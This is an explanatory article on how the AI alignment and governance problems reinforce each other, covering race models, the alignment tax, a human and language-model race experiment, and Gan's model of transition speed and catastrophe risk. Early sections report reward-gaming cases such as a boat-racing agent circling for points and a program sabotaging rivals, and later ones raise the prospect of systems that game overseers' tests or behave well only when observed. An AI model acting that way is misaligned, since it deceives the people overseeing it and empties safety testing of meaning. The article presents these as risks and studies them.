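# How the Alignment Problem and the Governance Problem Make Each Other Harder in the Transition to AGI

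## The alignment problem, the governance problem and the transition to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive work. People who study how its arrival could go wrong usually divide the subject into two problems. The alignment problem is the technical challenge of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The governance problem is how to get companies and states to agree on and enforce rules for how developers build AI and who controls it. Computer scientists do most of the work on alignment, while governance draws on political science, law and economics. The two groups have written about each other's problem for more than a decade because progress on either seems to depend on the other.

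### AGI and the transition

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how capable an AI must be to qualify. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare it with the most competent humans rather than typical ones, and reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that level. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That estimate already looks dated, since forecasts have quickly shifted to earlier dates and a few researchers hold that AGI is already here.

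Much of the concern about speed comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Each system helps write the code and run the experiments for the next, which is better at that work and so contributes more to the one after. Rendall and colleagues point out that this loop can run through chip design and production as well as software, and that each improvement also attracts money for further research. Sceptics answer that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement, manufacture and adoption before it changes anything, which would limit the pace.

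The transition is the period from AI that automates AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Nobody knows how long it will last. Its length matters to both problems because alignment researchers need time to find and test methods, and legislatures and diplomats need time to reach agreements.

As of December 2026, the most capable systems are agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing loop, though whether the transition has properly begun is disputed.

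### One failure of each kind

Either problem can remain unsolved even if the other is solved. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, lists several alignment failures in which nothing else went wrong. Researchers trained a program to race a boat, and it learned to collect its reward by driving in circles. A genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillating circuit instead turned its hardware into a receiver for radio waves from nearby computers. A tic-tac-toe program learned to win by sabotaging rival programs with a "memory bomb".

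These researchers wrote down one objective while having another in mind, and a powerful search process found a way to meet the first without the second. This happened without pressure from a rival firm or a tyrant in control of their machines. In a boat race the result is funny, and researchers can fix it by rewriting the scoring. Later systems are likely to be more worrying because, as Dafoe explains, a sufficiently intelligent system may be able to model the people overseeing it and game their tests. Passing a test would then stop being good evidence that the system is safe.

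Dafoe's example of the opposite case is a dictator with autonomous weapons. Rulers have historically needed willing officers and soldiers to repress their own people, and the possibility of refusal has been one check on them. Autonomous weapons remove that check, and better alignment research would only make them more dependable. If every weapon did exactly what the dictator intended, the alignment problem would be solved in the technical sense, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

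Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call these two kinds of harm misalignment and misuse. In misalignment, the harm arises despite good human intentions. In misuse, the system may work as designed, and the danger comes from what a person wants to do with it. Grey and Segerie add a further category, systemic risk, for harms that no single actor intended, such as power concentrating in a few hands as AI spreads through an economy. Governance has to deal with misuse, systemic risk and the pace at which all of this happens. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that the categories are rough, since most real cases mix several causes.

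### The technical question and the political ones

How to make a system pursue a goal is a technical question. Whose goal it should pursue, who decides that, and how fast developers should go are political questions. In everyday use, "alignment" tends to cover both kinds. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates some of these questions by dividing the subject into a technical half, how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative half, which values to encode. Gabriel focuses on the normative half. Because people disagree deeply about values, he looks for principles that treat them fairly and that most of them could support. In the narrower usage adopted above, only the technical half counts as the alignment problem, and the choice of values belongs to governance.

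Some researchers reject the division between the two problems. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as fundamentally a problem of governance, arguing that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". On this view, misalignment depends on how people specify objectives, who holds which information, and whose interests count in practice. This seems right for many commercial products, which may suit a company's shareholders better than its users. But it fits the boat-racing program badly, because driving in circles served nobody's interests, and changing who owned the program or whom it answered to would not have made it race. A technical problem remains after the political questions are answered, and keeping the two problems separate also makes it possible to ask how one affects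 the other.

Most definitions, including Gabriel's, leave out the question of how fast to move toward AGI. Of the political questions, this one bears most directly on alignment research, and it leads to the subject of racing.

### What makes competition a race

Ordinary competition becomes a dangerous race when the benefit of arriving first is large enough that developers trade safety for speed. For Dafoe, the defining feature of a race is large gains from relative advantage, so being ahead of the others matters more than being good in absolute terms. This gives an actor a strong incentive to give up other things it values, including safety, transparency and accountability, for a better chance of leading.

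The racers can be firms or states, and much official language in the United States already assumes a race between states. Rendall and colleagues quote a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump's remark that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the international race is so far partly an American assumption, though it could still become real.

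In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025, showing each participant the others' reasoning between rounds. "Competitive dynamics", their label for an AI race, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. These estimates are only expert opinion, and catastrophic harm meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower bar. When the panel assumed pragmatic countermeasures, it still gave five risks a better than 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities were among the five but competitive dynamics were not, so the experts apparently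 thought people could do a fair amount about racing.

Racing deserves particular attention because reducing it may lower several risks at once. Grey and Segerie class it as a risk amplifier, which makes misuse, misalignment and systemic harm all more likely and more severe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reaches a similar view and concludes that other policy measures may lower one risk while raising another, but measures that calm a race may well help with all of them.

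### Where the pairing came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the two problems in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book known mainly for its account of how hard it would be to control a machine much smarter than its makers. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of a late chapter on competition, projects may all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning if several are close to building advanced AI and the first to finish will benefit greatly. Bostrom proposed collaboration, which he expected to slow progress, increase the sharing of safety ideas and divide the gains more fairly. He wanted it to begin early, while nobody yet knew who would profit most from working alone, but he thought few people would then consider the project important enough to collaborate on.

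The same summary includes an early but lasting objection from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. He doubted that safety and capability were as separate as the argument required. Customers might reward careful companies, and systems that work closely with people might have to be safe to be useful at all. If so, a firm could invest heavily in safety out of self-interest.

Bostrom (2017), then director of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave a talk titled *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* at a conference in Asilomar, California, that January. He asked what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely, and gave three answers: solve intelligence, solve scalable control, and solve the AI governance problem. He also discussed openness, the practice of publishing AI research and code freely. He guessed that the leading developer might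 be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if research stayed fairly closed, a few months ahead if it was very open, and not ahead at all if it was completely open.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* explains why the size of that lead should matter. It defines the control problem as how to design AI systems that "do what their designers intend", and the political problem as how to get the people whom such AI empowers to use it for the common good. Openness helps with the political problem in one respect, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits. Preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But openness also makes the control problem harder by tightening the competition. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the system works. A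 developer with a long lead has time for this work, but one in a close contest who stops to do it may lose the lead to someone less careful. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, made the governance problem into a research field. He defined it as devising the norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he traced the Oxford group then working on the problem, almost a dozen people, back to the institute's earlier thinking about superintelligence and to Bostrom's book. Dafoe worried that safety may well require a high degree of caution before anyone deploys a powerful system, but that actors who gain a great deal from moving first "will be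 pressured to choose a sub-optimal level of caution". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expressed a similar concern, which Dafoe quoted on a lecture slide. Hassabis wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which "safety gets cut".

The agenda also considered how the difficulty of alignment affects governance, which has drawn less attention. Dafoe sorted opinions by how much safety would add to the cost of developing a system. On an easy view, preventing catastrophe adds perhaps 1 to 10%. On a middling view it adds 10 to 100%, and on a hard view more than 100%. If safety adds little to the cost, governments would have a manageable task. If safety greatly reduces performance, and small differences in performance bring large rewards, the governance problem becomes "much harder to solve" and may call for extreme measures. Dafoe also asked whether outsiders would be able to see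 that a system was safe, since outside oversight and agreements between rivals would both depend on this.

Bostrom and Dafoe reasoned from incentives, years before anyone could watch well-funded laboratories compete over systems like today's. Much of Dafoe's agenda consists of questions, but Dafoe also wrote that the right institutions might be nearly necessary and sufficient for handling the extreme risks, and that without them it might take "a technical miracle" to come through safely. That is a strong claim for governance, and an alignment researcher could fairly reply that no institution can enforce a safety standard that nobody knows how to meet.

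### Two directions of influence

Two causal claims come out of this history. The first is that competition hinders alignment research, because developers who fear losing their lead have less time, money and staff to spare for making systems safe, and less freedom to stop when they find a problem.

The state of alignment also affects rules and agreements. A regulator who wants to forbid unsafe systems needs a way to recognise them, and a state that promises restraint needs a way to know that its rival is keeping the same promise. How well researchers understand alignment determines whether such tests exist. It also determines how much speed or performance each party must give up under an agreement, and how tempting it is to break the agreement and win.

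## Why competing developers choose less safety than they want

Competition can hold back alignment only if making a system safe uses up something that a developer needs in order to win. Researchers call this the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where many alignment researchers write, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This cost can take the form of money, developers' time, extra computing power or worse performance. Dafoe's easy, middling and hard views of safety were guesses at the size of this tax.

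If the tax is zero, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is so high that alignment eliminates all of a system's performance, a developer must either deploy something unaligned or get no benefit from AI. The actual tax is probably between these extremes, according to the LessWrong entry.

In a 2019 talk that he shared in *AI Alignment Landscape*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can be willing to pay it, accepting the extra expense and holding a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can also reduce it by finding alignment methods that add so little expense and delay that developers would choose to use them anyway. A commenter there noted that much policy work amounts to improving people's ability to pay the tax.

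### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models how much safety a developer would give up to stay ahead of its rivals. The model is simple enough to solve by hand.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as hoped with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

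A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second might have a high e without hating its rivals.

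The remaining quantity, μ, is how much capability matters relative to cutting corners on safety. When μ is large, differences in capability far outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on precautions, but when it is small, the team that takes the fewest precautions usually wins.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Without knowledge of capabilities, all the teams face the same decision, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same value of s and no team would gain by changing its choice alone.

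Imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average, and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference between them is es. The team therefore gains ε × es/μ. Against this, its AI is now more dangerous by ε, but that only matters if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The cost is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost balance, so es/μ = 1/n, and

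s = μ/(ne),

with a ceiling of 1, since no team can be more than totally safe.

If μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. Adding teams raises the risk because each one is then less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

Both teams would prefer full safety to this result. When both choose s = 0.5, each has an even chance of winning and, if it wins, an even chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each could expect 0.5. But a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 while its rival stayed at 1 would raise its chance of winning to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The rival's payoff would fall to about 0.41, and it would have the same reason to cut. The undercutting stops at 0.5,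 because a team that then moved alone to 0.4 would expect only 0.238, and one that moved alone to 0.6 would expect 0.243. Neither team can bring about full safety for both by its own choice.

With μ still at 1, lowering e to 0.5 leads two teams to choose total safety, which removes the risk. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4 at that point, and they reach total safety only when e falls to 0.2. In general, the race becomes safe once e is no more than μ/n. To lower e, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They see less hope of changing μ, because it depends mostly on the technology.

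Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a contractual way to lower e. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The winner keeps less and the losers get some satisfaction from the donations, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks. If firms pledge half of the prize and regard that half going to charity as 40% as bad as a disaster, the paper's formula lowers an enmity of 1 to 0.625, which in the two-team example would raise safety from 0.5 to 0.8. Bova and colleagues also found that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. The weak point is enforcement, since a company that won a race to transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

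### What the teams know about each other

Teams that know more about their chances take more risks. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a strong team can choose more safety than a weak one. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. The runner-up can overtake the leader by setting its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's, so the leader has to choose a level at which overtaking would be too dangerous to be worthwhile. That level is Δ/e. A leader who is far ahead can be totally safe, but if the top two are equally capable, Δ is 0 and the winner takes no precautions. Bostrom's later argument about openness, that a long lead gives a developer time to install safeguards, has the same logic.

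The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor each other's. Knowledge makes the largest difference for two moderately hostile teams, which take full precautions when they know nothing but run about a 50% risk when each knows its own strength. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, which puts them closer to the right side of the table than the left, though they can keep unreleased models secret.

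Developers may still have reason to share some information. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of trust, which rivals may need to reach any agreement. The teams in their model cannot make agreements, so information can only help them compete.

### Whether fewer rivals would be safer

In most versions of this model, adding teams increases the danger. But it can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

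The model also assumes that one team builds AI and all the others then stop. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every developer ends up with a working system and that any of these systems can destroy everyone. Polborn's example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, a disaster for everyone no matter which country had built the bomb. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to lose the war to the Nazis than to run any such risk, but later he was prepared to go ahead if the odds were below about three in a million.

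In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but loosening them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance causes a catastrophe. The most reckless player's choice determines whether the group crosses that threshold, so anyone more careful than that player becomes less competitive without making anyone safer. As a result, the player who values victory most sets the level of restriction for everybody, even if others care much less about winning. If a slight advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, every player chooses the loosest restrictions possible, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

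Polborn finds that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes the players less reckless, provided that they value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite because, in their model, a team's own corner-cutting hurts it only if it wins, so the expected harm to it shrinks as more teams join. In Polborn's model, a careless player can die of its own carelessness whether or not it would have won. A small gain in strength is also less likely to decide the winner in a larger field, so a player gains less by being careless.

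In Polborn's model, every developer being totally reckless is always an equilibrium, because one careful developer cannot lower a risk that the others have already created. This result depends on a second reckless developer adding nothing to the danger. If each misaligned system brought its own separate chance of catastrophe, a developer could lower the risk by holding back, even while a rival raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) similarly argues that a pause by both sides can be the only equilibrium when the loser's system can also cause the catastrophe.

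Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise finds that total risk rises with the number of laboratories, even when each devotes a smaller share of its computing power to research.

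Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms. With fewer firms, each can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. With more, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in an article from their university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would also hit the firms that dropped out, so each may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AGI as an investment whose timing a firm can choose. It calls the conditions in which firms rush into a losing investment the "suicide region".

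The same cutoff determines whether giving firms more resources makes the race safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. In a market with few firms, they can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because each firm has enough to spend on both safety and speed, but in a crowded market they raise it. A government that restricts computing power could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how many developers it restricts. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This might make the race less intense, but it would also concentrate control of AGI, which is one of the things governance is supposed to prevent.

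These results could explain why some company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and continue to build it. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That is plausible, but a large company might also favour rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and the model provides no way to distinguish these motives.

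### People and language models in the same race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers choose repeatedly and watch their rivals. Polborn notes that taking turns can be enough for players to avoid the worst outcome, since each can see that the others have been careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment, which gives them a chance to slow down together.

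Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people make repeated choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against a rival who chose Unsafe, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 points, which the two split if they were tied.

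At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all the points they had earned. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers always kept their points.

Even when the maximum risk was 90%, taking a little risk was tempting. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe each end with 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, which averages out to about 99 points. The other player can reason the same way.

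The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe almost equally often at 60% and 90%. A group with a 10% maximum risk, added later, chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how the race was going.

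The clearest other pattern was that players answered a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own. When a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival in the race, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80 to 90%. Players who began with an Unsafe move also tended to make more Unsafe moves later.

The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who lagged were more likely to take the risk. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without controlling for each player's first move. The effect also seems to depend on the player's previous move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe, the estimates point slightly the other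 way, with leading players more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk the same people would have taken alone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and also that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An AI catastrophe would hurt many others. A developer who ignores that harm would have less reason for restraint than these players, who often chose Unsafe even when they could lose everything they had earned.

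*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), by a larger team that included the same two researchers, tested seven language models on the game and extended the race to as many as five players. In the larger races, a company's points in each round depended on how many others chose Safe. With three companies, for example, each earned about 0.33 if all chose Safe. If one switched to Unsafe, it earned 1.71 and the other two fell to 0.14.

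Before interpreting the models' choices, the team tested whether the models understood the game, mainly with 41 short questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of the race. Models could remember the rules well and still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Some later choices changed when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or changed how the models had to express their moves, even though the game stayed the same.

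The models had no common strategy. Two models that played Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to a rival's move or to being behind, and adding competitors did not consistently make play safer or more dangerous. These results are a useful warning to anyone who wants to simulate an AI race with language models instead of people, because a model's plausible choice may rest on a mistake about the position. They are poor evidence about how companies behave under competition.

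### Whether safety always costs speed

All this reasoning depends on safety slowing a developer down. Miles Brundage doubted in the discussion of Bostrom's book that safety and capability were so separate, and other researchers have since made the case more strongly. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment work may improve a system enough to outweigh the effort it takes. It reports an original survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. This doesn't mean they think the tax is negative, since compatible goals can still compete for the same staff and computers.

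The commercial side of Brundage's argument is easier to accept, because a product that ignores instructions or invents facts will lose customers to one that does not. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on how to support alignment work, calls that work important both commercially and for safety.

Suppose we add customers to Armstrong and colleagues' model, and they insist on a safety level of at least 0.6. A team then gains nothing in the race by going below 0.6, but going above it still slows the team down. With μ and e at 1, the five teams that would have chosen 0.2 now choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 40%. No team goes above 0.6, because the original calculation still applies there.

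The minimum level of safety that customers demand depends on which faults they notice. If a coding assistant deletes their files, they notice and can switch to a competitor the next day. They are much less likely to notice that a system behaves well only when it might be observed, or that it has a fault that will appear only once it is far more capable. A company that spends six months looking for such faults has little to show its customers afterward, and a competitor that skipped the search may have released a better product in that time.

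## How a faster race leaves less time for alignment research

Competition can make AI less safe even if no developer cuts its safety budget. Suppose a company always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. If a race shortens its path to AGI from six years to 18 months, its researchers have a quarter of the time to find problems, try out fixes and learn which fixes last.

Extra staff can make up for only part of this loss. They can run many experiments at once, but they can't design an experiment that builds on an earlier result until that result is in. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an essay about the developer of the Claude models, asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of sequential research. Nobody knows whether it does, but if so, a developer that reaches AGI in two years will lack the knowledge it needs, however much it spends.

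Safety knowledge also stays useful over time. A reliable way to catch a deceptive model would help with that model and every stronger one on which it still worked. The same discovery is worth much less if it comes after the most dangerous systems are already running.

### Putting a number on time

The economist Li Gan modeled this effect. In the model, the transition begins when AI can do all the coding in AI development. At full speed, each lab uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, and total computing power doubles every six months.

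Better models help with capability research, so progress accelerates. At full speed the transition takes 18 months. The labs take about 15 months to reach the midpoint of Gan's capability scale and only three more to reach the top. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the scale, so most of it arrives when researchers have the least time to respond.

The hazard, or the rate at which catastrophe threatens at any moment, is

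hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of using a system of the current capability, v is the speed at which capability is rising, and k is the danger of each step upward, since nobody yet knows how a newly trained system will behave. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger.

At a 5% safety share, research adds 0.086 units to S each month, or 1.03 units a year. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, a year of research makes later systems about 36% as dangerous as they would have been without it. A second year would lower this to about 13%.

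The chance of catastrophe over the whole transition is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. At full speed H is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance. Suppose instead that all the labs stop capability research for a year at the beginning, continue their safety research and install no new chips. The extra safety knowledge cuts the 1.39 to 0.49, and the systems already in use add about 0.02 during the year of waiting. H is then 0.51, which gives a 40% chance.

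### Why a racing lab turns down an extra month

If time is worth this much, labs that would be destroyed in the catastrophe should want more of it. Gan explains why they don't take it by comparing what a month of delay is worth to a single lab and to all the labs combined.

Suppose a common rule sets the same capability research share for every lab, at the level that maximizes their combined profits. The labs all reach AGI at the same time, so slowing down does not change any lab's chance of winning. The only cost is that profits come later, which Gan puts at 0.25% of their value per month. The labs should therefore accept another month of delay whenever it lowers the total hazard by more than 0.0025.

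A lab that chooses its own speed has two more reasons to hurry. One is the hazard externality, the danger that a lab's speed imposes on others. A catastrophe would wipe out all three labs in the model, but each lab counts only its own loss and so ignores two-thirds of the harm. This triples the safety benefit it requires to accept a month's delay, from 0.0025 to 0.0075.

The other reason is the contest for commercial leadership. In Gan's calibration, being a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating it by 2.5. This adds another 0.075 to the reduction in total hazard that a racing lab requires before it accepts a month's delay. The total required reduction is about 0.083, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

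| Conditions, with three labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

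The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to a 3.1% research share. Safety research gets 5% of computing power in every row. If each lab devotes 25% to safety instead, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6% in a race and 4.1% under a common rule. Racing labs would then put all their remaining computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers.

The common rule in the fourth row is close to a ban. At 0.06%, capability research nearly stops, and the labs finish within six years only because their total computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in that time. It is easier to imagine a government imposing a delay of at most one year, but that leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

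The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan starts with the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If Gan starts with the hazard externality, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs only a third as large a reward to justify speeding up, so the same prize gives it a stronger incentive.

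Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule lowers this to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% or 20% of the improvement, depending on the order, and 44% on average, so the hazard externality causes slightly more of the danger than the contest does. Shrinking the winner's prize, as a windfall clause would, therefore helps less than in the 75% case, and making labs answer for the danger they impose on others matters more.

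Even so, Gan probably understates the hazard externality. The calculation counts the labs' losses but no one else's, and nearly everyone who would suffer from an AI catastrophe owns no part of a lab. The common rule is therefore best for the labs as a group. A government that also counted its citizens' lives might want to go slower still, though it would have to weigh this against the diseases that better AI might cure sooner.

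### Slowing down alone and publishing everything

A careful lab might reduce the risk by slowing down first. When one of Gan's three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. A milder cut to 10% lowers the chance only to 68%.

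The rivals slow down here because the leading prize is large compared with each lab's other potential gains. If the prize were smaller, they could respond to a modest cut by speeding up. A voluntary promise would not last in either case, because each lab could still gain by breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed, and Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

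In this model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. A discovery moves every lab forward equally, so no lab can get ahead by making it. Each lab also bears the full danger of the progress it causes, in proportion to the benefit it gets.

Bostrom expected openness to make safety worse, because the developers he considered could still get ahead by skipping precautions. In Gan's scenario, labs share one frontier and keep safety effort fixed, so they have no way to compete. Gan notes that real labs would publish late, keep some research private and help foreign rivals. They would also differ in their chips, their engineering and how long they tested a system before using it. Real openness would therefore look more like Bostrom's case than Gan's, unless something stopped labs from competing in these ways.

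### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies as inputs to the model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered these figures "for the sake of example" and wrote that they were highly uncertain about the speed of the transition and the difficulty of alignment. They also guessed that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

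Gan applied that 40% to a different policy, a year-long pause, and then chose the rate of learning that would produce it, 0.086 units a month. The worked example therefore assumes that the pause lowers the risk to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of alignment research reduces the danger from later systems.

Gan set the strength of the contest in a similar way. The model assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and that the winner's prize is half of what the industry stands to gain. Gan then solved for how much a month's head start must improve a lab's odds of winning to make that much research worthwhile. The model can't establish whether companies are racing, but it does show that impatience and the hazard externality alone would not make labs run a 75% risk at that speed, so something else, such as a large reward for leading, would have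 to push them.

The formula for safety knowledge also rests on an optimistic assumption about the benefit of delay. Each month of research removes the same proportion of the remaining danger, no matter how long the work has gone on. After 69 months, the remaining danger is about a quarter of one percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge. In practice, researchers may run out of easy problems, or find that no method works on one part of the problem. If so, the common rule's 6% is much too low.

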